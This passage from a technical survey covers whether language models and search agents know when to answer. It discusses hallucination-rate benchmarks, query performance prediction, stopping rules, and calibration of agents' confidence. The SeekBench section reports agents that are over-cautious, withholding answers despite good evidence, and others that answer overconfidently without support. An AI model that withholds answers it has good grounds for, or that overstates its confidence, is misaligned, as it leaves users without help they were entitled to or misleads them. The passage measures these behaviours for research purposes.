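Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For the strongest current models, the best evidence on whether they can tell which facts they know comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models get no search tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining (declining to answer) is better than being wrong.

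A grading model sorts the responses into *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

the share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

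The hallucination rate also depends on how readily a model abstains, so these figures don't show that Gemini 4 Argon knows its limits about fifteen times better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Imagine a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but cannot tell which 60. If it never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%. If it abstains on 90 questions chosen at random, it gives about six right answers and four wrong ones, and its rate is 4 / 94, or about 4%. Random abstention therefore brings the model to Argon's rate without any self-knowledge, though it loses nearly all its right answers.

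Several results show the effect of a model's willingness to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high effort. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in the same listing, 8%, though its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters and it presumably knows far less than the leading models. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested by their main score, 100 × (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions.

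Accuracy helps to separate the two explanations, because abstaining at random removes right answers along with wrong ones. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that this model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Accuracy fell only from 56% to 55% in Artificial Analysis' listing. The newer model failed to answer about 45% of questions correctly, so a drop of 38 points means that roughly 17 in every 100 questions went from a wrong answer to an abstention or a partly right one. Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers than wrong ones, so replacing that many wrong answers by abstaining at random would have lowered accuracy by at least 20 points, rather than one. Unless the newer model had also learned many new facts, it must have been quite good at picking which answers to withhold. These figures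 cannot show whether Gemini 3 Pro had the same ability and didn't use it.

OpenAI's models changed similarly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

A hallucination rate of zero is not the right target either. On the benchmark's main score, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing. Answering with a probability *p₀* of being right is therefore worth 2*p₀* − 1 on average, so a well-calibrated model should answer whenever *p₀* is above one half. It would get three in ten of the questions with a *p₀* of 0.7 wrong, and each error would count as a hallucination. The prompt gives no probability threshold for "confident", so two models with identical self-knowledge can score differently because they use different thresholds.

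An agent with a search tool should usually require more confidence before answering from memory, since it can look up what it would otherwise guess. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit such work. They give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 on high effort. Their suggestion assumes that a model that declines to answer without tools would search if it had them. Wu and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They compared models' reported need for tools with their actual tool calls, and the two matched fairly well in one model but poorly in others.

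## Can query performance prediction tell an agent that a search has failed?

After an agent searches, it has to judge the results as well as its own memory. Query performance prediction (QPP) estimates the quality of a set of results, so it could warn the agent that a search has failed, which search tools rarely do. Researchers developed QPP for ordinary search engines, which could ask the user to rephrase a query when the estimate was low. Many predictors require little extra computation because they need only numbers that the retriever has already computed. In tests so far, though, QPP has been better at predicting whether a search found relevant documents than whether the agent would answer correctly.

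### Clear and vague queries

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, imagine a soccer fan who searches a collection of news articles from 1988 for "World Cup". Most of the articles that use those words often are about chess tournaments, so the soccer articles are scattered down the list. Their method detects such queries by comparing the vocabulary of the results with that of the whole collection. If the results share a topic, a few words will be far more common in them than elsewhere, whereas results on a mix of topics will have a vocabulary much like the collection's.

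The method first builds a distribution over words for the query *Q*:

P(*w* | *Q*) = Σ_D P(*w* | *D*) P(*D* | *Q*).

Here *D* runs over the documents that contain at least one query word, P(*w* | *D*) is roughly how often the word *w* occurs in *D*, and P(*D* | *Q*) is larger for documents that use the query's words more. The clarity score is the relative entropy between this distribution and the collection's own word frequencies, P(*w* | *C*):

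clarity(*Q*) = Σ_w P(*w* | *Q*) log₂ [P(*w* | *Q*) / P(*w* | *C*)].

A word that makes up 8% of the query's distribution and 1% of the collection contributes 0.08 × log₂ 8 = 0.24 bits, while a word equally common in both contributes nothing. A request for predictions about the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, and the largest contribution came from "bank", which was not in the query. The query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored only 0.37 bits.

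Cronen-Townsend and colleagues then checked whether clearer queries got better results. They measured the quality of results by average precision, which is high when relevant documents are near the top of the list. They compared it with clarity using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two measures put the queries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across several standard test collections, ρ was between 0.37 and 0.58.

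The clarity score is a post-retrieval predictor, because it needs the results. A pre-retrieval predictor uses only the query and statistics about the collection. A simple one averages the inverse document frequency (IDF) of the query's words,

IDF(*w*) = log₁₀ (*N* / *n_w*),

where *N* is the number of documents and *n_w* the number that contain *w*. A word found in one document in a thousand has an IDF of 3, and a word found in one in ten has an IDF of 1. Rare words narrow a search, so a high average suggests a specific query. Its correlations with average precision were between 0.29 and 0.47, lower than the clarity score's on all but one of the test sets. An agent could use such a predictor to choose a query before paying for a search, but it cannot learn from it that a particular retriever has just returned rubbish.

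Neither kind of predictor has access to what the searcher wanted. One topic in the tests concerned the financial health of the telephone company MCI. Someone, probably using a program, had expanded the name into "Multiport Communications Interface". The resulting query got a high clarity score but an average precision of zero, because it was about a different subject. Search agents write their own queries, so they can make the same mistake.

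Comparing different wordings of the same request was also harder than comparing different requests. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues looked at dozens of wordings of each request and found an average correlation within a request of about 0.25. This matters because an agent often has to decide whether its latest wording is better than the one before.

### Predicting from scores and embeddings

Most later predictors skip the words and look at the retriever's scores. The simplest takes the maximum score, on the reasoning that a retriever with a very strong match has probably found something. The best known uses the spread of the scores. Shtok, Kurland and colleagues, in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*, argued that when a retriever matches documents on their surface wording, widely spread scores near the top indicate little query drift, meaning few results on topics unrelated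 to the query. Their measure, normalised query commitment (NQC), is the standard deviation of the top *k* scores divided by a reference score for the collection:

NQC(*Q*) = (1 / *s_C*) × √[(1 / *k*) Σᵢ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²].

Here *sᵢ* is the score of the *i*th result, *s̄* is the mean of the *k* scores, and *s_C* is the score the whole collection would get if it were one long document. Dividing by *s_C* makes queries easier to compare.

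Take two invented lists of five results with the same mean, and let *s_C* be 8 for both:

| List | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | NQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 20, 11, 10, 10, 9 | 12 | 4.05 | 0.51 |
| Flat | 13, 12, 12, 12, 11 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

In the first list, the differences from the mean are 8, −1, −2, −2 and −3. Their squares add up to 82, and the square root of 82/5 is 4.05. In the second, the squares add up to 2, which gives 0.63. The first search's NQC score is therefore more than six times as high as the second's.

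Five excellent documents with scores of 21, 20, 20, 20 and 19 would also have a standard deviation of 0.63, so their NQC would be as low as the flat list's. Researchers usually avoid this problem by computing NQC over about 100 results, even if the agent reads only the top three, so that the standard deviation reflects the gap between the good documents and the many weaker ones.

Dense retrievers, which represent queries and documents as vectors called embeddings, allow another kind of predictor. Vlachou and Macdonald (2023), in *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, compared a very successful query with a very unsuccessful one. The successful query's top documents closely resembled one another and its lower-ranked documents did not, while the other query showed less of a contrast. They turned this into a ratio:

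pair ratio = (mean similarity among the top documents) / (mean similarity among the bottom documents).

If the top documents have an average similarity of 0.8 and the bottom ones 0.5, the ratio is 1.6. A-Pair-Ratio is a version of this measure. Dense-QPP, from Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Framework for Query Performance Prediction in Conversational Search*, instead measures the smallest box that encloses the embeddings of the query and its top documents. The volume of such a box is

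volume = Π_j (maxᵢ *e_ij* − minᵢ *e_ij*),

where *e_ij* is the *j*th coordinate of the *i*th embedding. A small box means that the documents are close to the query and to one another, which predicts a good search.

The old score-based measures have held up well. In *Breaking Flat*, Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026) tested 13 predictors on eight retrieval systems and 97 queries. NQC tied for first place at predicting average precision, ahead of two predictors trained on relevance judgments. Its rank correlation was 0.38 on Kendall's τ, which is usually lower than Spearman's ρ. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.38 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.55.

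### Two search agents, three retrievers

Tian and colleagues (2025) applied these predictors to Search-R1 and to R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agents answered the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions, again reading the top three Wikipedia passages from each search. Only Search-R1 had trained on questions from this dataset.

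Each agent worked with three retrievers. BM25 matches words. MonoT5 is a neural model that reorders BM25's top 20 passages. E5 is a dense retriever that can find passages that share no words with the query.

| Agent | Retriever | Exact match | Answer F1 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 2.52 |
| Search-R1 | MonoT5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 2.19 |
| Search-R1 | E5 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
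| R1-Searcher | BM25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 2.20 |
| R1-Searcher | MonoT5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| R1-Searcher | E5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.99 |

With better retrievers, both agents answered more accurately after fewer rounds of reasoning and searching, so they do respond to what they find, at least on average. Longer runs also tended to end in worse answers. For Search-R1, the number of iterations correlated with answer F1 at about −0.3 with every retriever.

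Predicted quality fell over the first five queries of a run on nearly every predictor. Easy questions drop out after one or two searches, so the average for the fourth query covers only questions that were still unresolved by then. The average would fall even if no agent ever wrote a worse query than its previous one, so the decline doesn't establish that agents' queries get worse. Tian and colleagues give a similar explanation, and also suggest that poor results may add noise to the model's reasoning and lead it astray.

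They then compared the predicted quality of each run's first query with the F1 of its final answer. These are the Spearman correlations, with a dash where a predictor does not suit the retriever:

| Predictor | Search-R1, BM25 | Search-R1, MonoT5 | Search-R1, E5 | R1-Searcher, BM25 | R1-Searcher, MonoT5 | R1-Searcher, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
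| Maximum score | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Dense-QPP | – | – | 0.19 | – | – | 0.08 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | – | – | 0.25 | – | – | 0.03 |

The correlations are all positive, but none is above 0.25, while QPP's correlations can exceed 0.5 when it predicts the quality of ordinary search results. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, and half were right, a ρ of 0.25 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. That is near the low end of what the better uncertainty estimates achieved before searching, though those were tested on a different model.

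### Why the correlation is weak

Part of the explanation is that Tian and colleagues scored only the first query. Search-R1 averaged two or more iterations per question, so it could often recover from a poor first search or go wrong after a good one. They expect that combining the estimates from a whole run would predict answer quality better.

Some predictors also work poorly with some retrievers. When Search-R1 used MonoT5, NQC's correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the maximum score on the same searches. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) note in *RAQG-QPP* that the distribution of scores strongly affects score-based predictors, especially when a neural ranker's scores have fixed limits. If a ranker scores every decent passage close to the upper limit, the spread of scores carries little information. Score-based predictors can still work well with neural retrieval, as Meng and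 Aliannejadi (2023) found in *Query Performance Prediction* for a dense retriever in conversational search.

A deeper problem is that a relevant passage may be useless to the model. In Search-R1's failed run on "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?", the results were on topic and probably quite coherent, but they did not contain the answer. Most of these predictors would likely not have given them low scores.

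The model may also answer correctly after a failed search because it learned the answer in training. Tian and colleagues include a run in which Search-R1 is asked who will take the throne after the queen dies. It searches twice and answers "Charles, Prince of Wales", which a model of this size had very likely already learned. They did not test how often this happens, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter.

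Even a perfect detector of failed searches may correlate imperfectly with whether an agent's answers are right, because the agent may already know the answer when a search fails. Suppose that 40 of 100 searches fail, and that the agent is always right after a successful search but right after a failed one only if it already knew the answer. If the agent knows none of the answers, the correlation is perfect. If it knows 40% of them, whether or not the search fails, the correlation falls to 0.69, and if it knows 70%, to 0.45.

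QPP can therefore detect some gaps in the retrieved evidence, but it doesn't directly measure gaps in the agent's own knowledge. If an agent looks up the capital of France and finds only pages about French cheese, it should get a low estimate, but it can still answer "Paris" if it knows the capital. If it doesn't know, it has reason to search again or decline to answer. To tell these cases apart, the agent also needs an estimate of what it can answer without the search results.

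### Choosing among rewritten queries

If an agent can word a query in several ways, query performance prediction (QPP) might help it pick one before generating a full answer. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 questions from TREC-RAG 2024, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o rewrote each question 30 times, using six methods, and BM25 and a dense retriever each searched more than 138 million passages. A language model then wrote an answer from the top five passages. The system was a fixed pipeline rather than an agent that could search again.

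The table gives two scores for each way of choosing the query. The answer score measures how many facts the answer supported from a list made by human assessors. The ranking score, nDCG@5, is high when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first five results.

| Query used | BM25: answer | BM25: ranking | Dense: answer | Dense: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.377 | 0.557 |
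| Best single rewriting method | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.520 |
| Highest maximum IDF | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.398 | 0.532 |
| Highest average IDF | 0.372 | 0.274 | 0.415 | 0.538 |
| Highest NQC | 0.381 | 0.331 | 0.388 | 0.580 |
| Perfect choice by ranking | 0.395 | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.723 |
| Perfect choice by answer | 0.511 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.568 |

Choosing the query that contains the rarest word raised BM25's answer score from 0.273 to 0.398. Most of that gain comes from rewriting the question rather than from choosing among the rewrites, since always using the best single rewriting method already gives 0.371. The remaining gain of 0.027 is small for a test of 56 questions, especially since this predictor was the best of 25.

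The two rows for perfect choices show that even perfect QPP, in its traditional sense of predicting relevance, would leave most of the possible improvement in answers unrealised. An ideal predictor of ranking quality would have raised the BM25 answer score to only 0.395, about the same as looking for a rare word. With the dense retriever, it would have done worse than average IDF. Some of the possible improvement, to 0.511 and 0.533, is surely luck from taking the best of many attempts. NQC shows the same mismatch with the dense retriever, where its correlation across rewritten queries was 0.33 with ranking quality and −0.04 with answer quality.

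Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that predictors should aim to predict answer quality. The mismatch may also have another cause. Some of the rewriting methods add a made-up passage or answer to the question, and the model that wrote the final answer saw the query as well as the search results. If it saw the rewritten version, a long query full of rare words could have improved the answer by supplying GPT-4o's knowledge, whatever the search returned.

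### Predicting whether the results are enough

A predictor can also estimate whether the results contain an answer, which is closer to what an agent needs to know. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, built such a predictor for a system at the Czech nuclear regulator, whose data was too sensitive to send to an outside company's model. Their predictor uses 24 features. Most describe the shape of the score list, such as how much of the drop in score from the first to the tenth result occurs right after the first, and five describe the question, including its length. They trained a small classifier on examples labeled by whether at least one of the top results contained a full answer.

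They tested it on 14,514 questions about scanned pages in eight fields, including physics, finance and pharmaceuticals. Its average AUROC was 0.856 when they trained it separately for each field. A Qwen3.5 model that read the retrieved pages and judged whether they were sufficient scored 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds per question instead of 2 milliseconds. The Qwen model was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.77 that the pages were sufficient when the search had failed.

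The predictor's advantage depends heavily on training data from the same field. When Veselý and colleagues tested it on a field left out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.706. The judge was also a fairly small model with its reasoning mode off, so a stronger judge might well match the predictor.

The test on the regulator's own documents included 500 artificial questions about topics they did not cover. The predictor separated these from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.864 for the judge. The maximum retrieval score was no better than chance, at 0.489. A retriever can give a fairly high score to the least bad page, but its scores for an unanswerable question tend to be flat, which the shape features detect. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system would still have tried to answer 12% of the unanswerable questions. Adding the judge's verdict as a 25th feature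 reduced this to 6–7%. GPT-4o wrote all the questions in this test, and real users may ask about missing topics in ways that are harder to detect.

Questions that need several facts are a harder test, because a search can find one passage and miss another. Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, counted a search as successful only if the top five passages included every one needed. A retrieval pipeline that used a language model to judge passages failed on 39.5% of 514 test questions from MuSiQue. Bacellar trained a logistic model to predict success from nine features, eight based on retrieval scores and one on question length, and had the system abstain when predicted success was low.

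| Questions answered | Share of them with failed retrieval |
|---|---|
| 100% | 39.5% |
| 70% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 20.6% |

Abstaining at random would have left the failure rate at 39.5%, so the model's estimates clearly help identify failed searches. But at 50%, the system withheld answers to 257 questions, including about 107 for which retrieval had succeeded. The estimates predict only whether the passages were retrieved, so the system could still answer wrongly with them or correctly without them.

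The most useful single feature on MuSiQue was the length of the question, which a system can measure without searching. Longer questions tend to combine more facts, so a prediction that seems to assess the evidence partly reflects how hard the question is. On HoVer, a set of claims to verify, the most useful feature was the average score of the top three passages.

Bacellar also tested whether a developer could reliably limit the failure rate. The obvious method is to choose a threshold that meets the limit on one set of questions and then use it on new ones. Over 2,000 random splits of the MuSiQue questions, this method exceeded the limit in 56–67% of splits, depending on the limit. A more cautious method, which allows for sampling error, exceeded it in only 4–7%. With a limit of 30% failures, the cautious method answered 64% of questions, compared with 80% for the obvious one. With a limit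 of 20%, about 500 labelled questions were too few for it to guarantee any threshold in 60% of the splits, so it abstained on every question in those splits.

### Putting the estimate into an agent

In 2023, before agents like Search-R1, Faggioli and colleagues suggested using QPP to adjust a search system's behaviour during a conversation. In a search agent, the most direct use is as a filter. The software around the model would compute the estimate after each search and hide the results from the model if it fell below a threshold. Tian and colleagues proposed this in 2025 but left it for future work. The closest tests described here are by Veselý and colleagues and by Bacellar, who used thresholds to decide whether a fixed pipeline should answer. They did not test removing poor results during an agent's run, when the agent could still try another query.

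Another option is to send the model a message, for example that the search has probably failed, and let it choose what to do. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tries this with a QPP detector that makes the search tool refuse. Unlike a filter, a message lets the model combine the warning with its existing knowledge, but this only works if the model doesn't ignore the warning.

QPP could also serve as a reward during training, to teach the model to write queries that retrieve better results. Tian and colleagues suggested this too, but neither they nor the later studies of query choice, sufficiency and abstention trained an agent that way. The agent would get feedback on every search instead of only on its final answer, but it could learn to raise the estimate without finding what it needs. "Multiport Communications Interface" would have earned a high reward for clarity, as would any precisely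 worded query about something the model already knew. Such a reward would at least have to be combined with one for correct answers.

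## Can an agent tell when it has found enough?

A query performance predictor rates one set of results at a time. After several searches, an agent has to judge everything it has gathered to decide whether to stop, and then how confident to be in its answer. In one large test, agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without good evidence in about a third of cases, which was less often than the model they started from. The confidence that agents state after searching is usually too high, but it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

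### What each search adds

To find out what an agent could have answered at each point in a run, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made it answer early. After every iteration (a query, its results and the reasoning that follows), they inserted the marker that opens an answer, took the model's most likely answer, and compared it with the reference. They did the same before the first search. Partial answer quality, *Pᵢ*, is the F1 score of the forced answer after iteration *i*. Partial utility is the change from one iteration to the next:

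*Uᵢ* = *Pᵢ* − *Pᵢ₋₁*.

Take the question "In which town was the composer of *The Planets* born?", with the reference answer "Cheltenham". In this invented run, the agent searches four times:

| Iteration | Query | Forced answer | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | London | 0 | – |
| 1 | composer of The Planets | London | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Gustav Holst birthplace | Cheltenham, England | 0.67 | +0.67 |
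| 3 | Cheltenham England | Cheltenham | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| 4 | Gustav Holst home | Thaxted | 0 | −1.00 |

The search for Holst's birthplace is decisive. The next search raises the score only because the agent drops a word that isn't in the reference, and the last search leads it to a town where Holst lived later. The agent should have stopped after iteration 2 or 3.

Iteration 1 has a utility of zero, but the agent needed it to learn Holst's name. Partial utility measures a search's immediate effect on the answer, so a search that only makes the next one possible scores zero.

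Tian and colleagues ran Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on about 22,000 questions from three datasets whose questions need several facts:

| Agent | Dataset | F1 before searching | Final F1 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| Search-R1 | 2Wiki | 0.27 | 0.43 | 3.5 |
| Search-R1 | MuSiQue | 0.12 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| R1-Searcher | HotpotQA | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| R1-Searcher | 2Wiki | 0.07 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
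| R1-Searcher | MuSiQue | 0.05 | 0.27 | 2.7 |

For both agents, most iterations changed nothing. A typical run had just one iteration that changed the answer much, and it tended to come early. Runs that ended better than they began usually improved within the first few iterations, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Runs that ended worse usually declined early too, and rarely recovered with further searching.

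This suggests that the agents often search for too long, but not every iteration with zero utility was wasted. Some were necessary first steps, like the search for Holst's name. Others came from questions that the agents never got right. Agents also finish easy questions early, as they did in the QPP results, so late searches would look unproductive even if the agents stopped sensibly.

The forced answers may also understate what an agent knows. Both agents use Qwen2.5-7B, yet before searching, Search-R1 scored more than twice as high as R1-Searcher on every dataset. R1-Searcher may know about as much as Search-R1 but answer badly without searching because it learned in training to search first.

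### Predicting when to stop

In real use there is no reference answer, so the system has to predict quality and utility from the run itself. Tian and colleagues tried signals that need no training, including query performance prediction (QPP) scores for the latest results, the overlap between the latest and previous results, and the similarity between the latest reasoning and the reasoning before the first search. If two queries in a row return almost the same passages, for instance, the agent may be stuck.

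They also fine-tuned small language models to predict quality or utility from the text of the run. Another signal was the probability that the agent assigned to its own forced answer. A small neural network then combined the signals from the last one, three or five iterations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values (Pearson's *r*, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none) with three iterations:

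| Signals | Search-R1: quality | Search-R1: utility | R1-Searcher: quality | R1-Searcher: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained signals | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained text models | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the forced answer | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| All combined | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The highest correlation between predicted and actual answer quality was 0.438, for Search-R1 using only the latest iteration. This means the predictions account for about a fifth (0.19) of the variation in answer quality. The correlation is higher than in the 2025 attempts to predict these agents' answers from the first query's QPP score, where none exceeded 0.25, though the questions and the type of correlation were different.

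Utility is harder to predict because it depends on both the current answer and the previous one. R1-Searcher's probability for its own answer carried almost no information about either target. An agent that used this probability to decide when to stop would do little better than chance.

Tian and colleagues turned the predictions into a stopping rule with one threshold for quality and one for utility. If the latest iteration's predicted scores exceed both thresholds, the agent stops and gives its current answer. If they exceed neither, but an earlier iteration had high predicted quality, the agent stops and goes back to that earlier answer. Otherwise it continues. With accurate predictions, the rule would have stopped the Holst run after iteration 2.

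The test covered only Search-R1, which averaged 3.21 iterations when left to stop on its own. With thresholds of 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for utility, the average fell by 11% to 2.86, and the agent kept 97.6% of its answer quality. Raising the utility threshold to 0.3 preserved 98.5% of the quality but added 0.06 iterations to the average. Stopping every run after the same number of iterations reduced answer quality much more.

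The search iterations this rule skips are about half as useful as the average one. Search-R1's average F1 over all the questions was about 0.45, so a 2.4% loss is about 0.011. Dividing that by the 0.35 iterations saved gives a loss of about 0.03 per skipped iteration, compared with a gain of 0.06 from the average iteration. If F1 stands in for the chance of a right answer, skipping these iterations is worthwhile only when each one costs more than about 3% of the value of a right answer.

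Two other systems approach stopping differently, as Tian and colleagues describe them. Stop-RAG treats it as a decision process with a limited number of steps. In the general form of such a process, the value of a state *s* with *t* searches left is

*V_t*(*s*) = max { *q*(*s*), E[*V_{t−1}*(*s′*)] − *c* },

where *q*(*s*) is the expected quality of an answer given now, *s′* is the state after one more search, and *c* is the cost of that search. This is the earlier rule for a sequence of searches, written out step by step, and it gives the search for Holst's name the credit that partial utility denies it. SIM-RAG instead uses a second language model as a critic, which judges whether the evidence gathered so far is sufficient. A critic can catch an agent that is about to answer too early, but a verdict of "insufficient" doesn't show whether another search would help.

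### Do agents wait for good evidence?

A forced answer can be right because the model already knew it, so the quality of partial answers does not by itself measure the evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that examines the evidence directly. Each set of search results gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient, for an evidence state from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). Three experts annotated 190 trajectories totalling more than 1,800 steps. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed reasonably well with theirs, then labelled 28,493 trajectories from seven question-answering datasets.

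Shao and colleagues removed questions from SeekBench if agents could answer them without searching in at least one of three attempts. SeekBench therefore tests only evidence gaps. This makes it fairer to count an answer without good evidence as a mistake, since the agent probably did not know the answer already.

They compared Qwen2.5-7B, the same model prompted with examples, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning:

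| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Prompted with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| All trained agents | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

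Training nearly halved the rate of premature answers. It also made agents over-cautious more often, though most of that increase came from Search-R1. Waiting for evidence was worthwhile, because the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without any support.

Calibration error improved much less than the rate of premature answers, falling only from 0.329 to 0.309. In SeekBench, this measure compares the agent's decisions to answer, rather than its stated confidence, with a policy of answering if and only if the evidence is good:

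CE = Σ_k P(*E* = *k*) × |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − π(*k*)|.

*E* is the evidence state, and π(*k*) is 1 when *k* = 2 and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues compute the error for each trajectory and average the results. Suppose half of an agent's turns have good evidence, and it answers on 20% of those and none of the others. Its error is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even though it never answers too early. The real agents were similarly slow to answer. ASearcher and DeepResearcher answered on about a fifth of the turns with good evidence, and Search-R1 on 8.5%.

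Some of this apparent slowness comes from how SeekBench grades evidence. Under its grading prompt, evidence is good if the results answer the agent's query, even if they don't answer the user's question. A page naming Holst as the composer of *The Planets* would count as good evidence, yet the agent would be wrong to stop there. The same flaw can hide premature answers, because an agent that stopped there would not count as overconfident. Shao and colleagues also report, in an analysis of timing, that trained agents answered before the evidence was good in 76.5% of trajectories, which is hard to reconcile with the 35.3% in their main results.

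SeekBench also checks whether the retrieved evidence supports the facts in each step of an agent's reasoning. On steps that assess what the agent knows or still lacks, the model prompted with examples scored 0.28, and the trained agents did worse. Search-R1 scored 0.63 when it summarised evidence but only 0.12 when it assessed what it knew or lacked, even when it had good evidence. Reinforcement learning seems to have made these agents better at choosing when to answer, but not at describing in writing what is missing.

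The grading is harsh here too, because a step with no factual claims counts as unsupported. "I still need to find the composer's birthplace" would fail, although it correctly identifies the gap. An agent can therefore score low because it writes short notes to itself, even if it judges its evidence well.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard this is to grade. A ReSearch agent, asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, found a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. It then wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question was about, searched again, and answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues treat the extra searching as unnecessary and the answer as correct. But Channel 5 only took over the programme in 2011, and Paddy Doherty won its first celebrity series, so the agent had good reason to doubt its answer and should not have dropped that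 doubt.

### How confident are agents after searching?

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence in its final answer is to ask for a number. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions. Both were badly overconfident. At 90–94% stated confidence, even the better model was right only 53% of the time.

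The prompt may have made this worse by instructing the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one. An agent that has to guess can still report low confidence, but such instructions do little to encourage it.

Their confidence was still useful for ranking answers. Almost no answers given with confidence below 70% were right, while accuracy above 95% confidence was more than double the average. Ou and colleagues used this to decide when an agent should try a question again. They chose a confidence threshold on a separate set of questions, then let the agent retry until its confidence exceeded the threshold or it had made ten attempts. In the version that did best on BrowseComp, the agent also saw its rejected answers and had to give a new one.

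With this method, gpt-oss-120b scored 54.5% in an average of 3.9 attempts, compared with 33.8% in one attempt and 47.5% with a majority vote over ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved on BrowseComp, from 29.5% to 41.8%. But on the Chinese version it scored 54.3%, below its 59.9% with a majority vote. Forbidding earlier answers can hurt when the agent was right the first time but not confident enough.

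*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with three ways of eliciting confidence, which all overestimated the agents' success rate but still helped to rank attempts. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. A correction like the one Ding and colleagues applied to confidence before searching could lower these estimates.

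Comparing agents is easier when they all search the same documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore took 830 BrowseComp questions and built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, with human-checked evidence for every question. Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, tested newer models on it. Their method splits the question into clues, searches for each one separately, and gives the agent the five best documents before it starts its own search. Here are some of the results from both papers, with calibration error in percentage points:

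| Agent | Search set-up | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Dense retriever | 35.4% | 54.7 |
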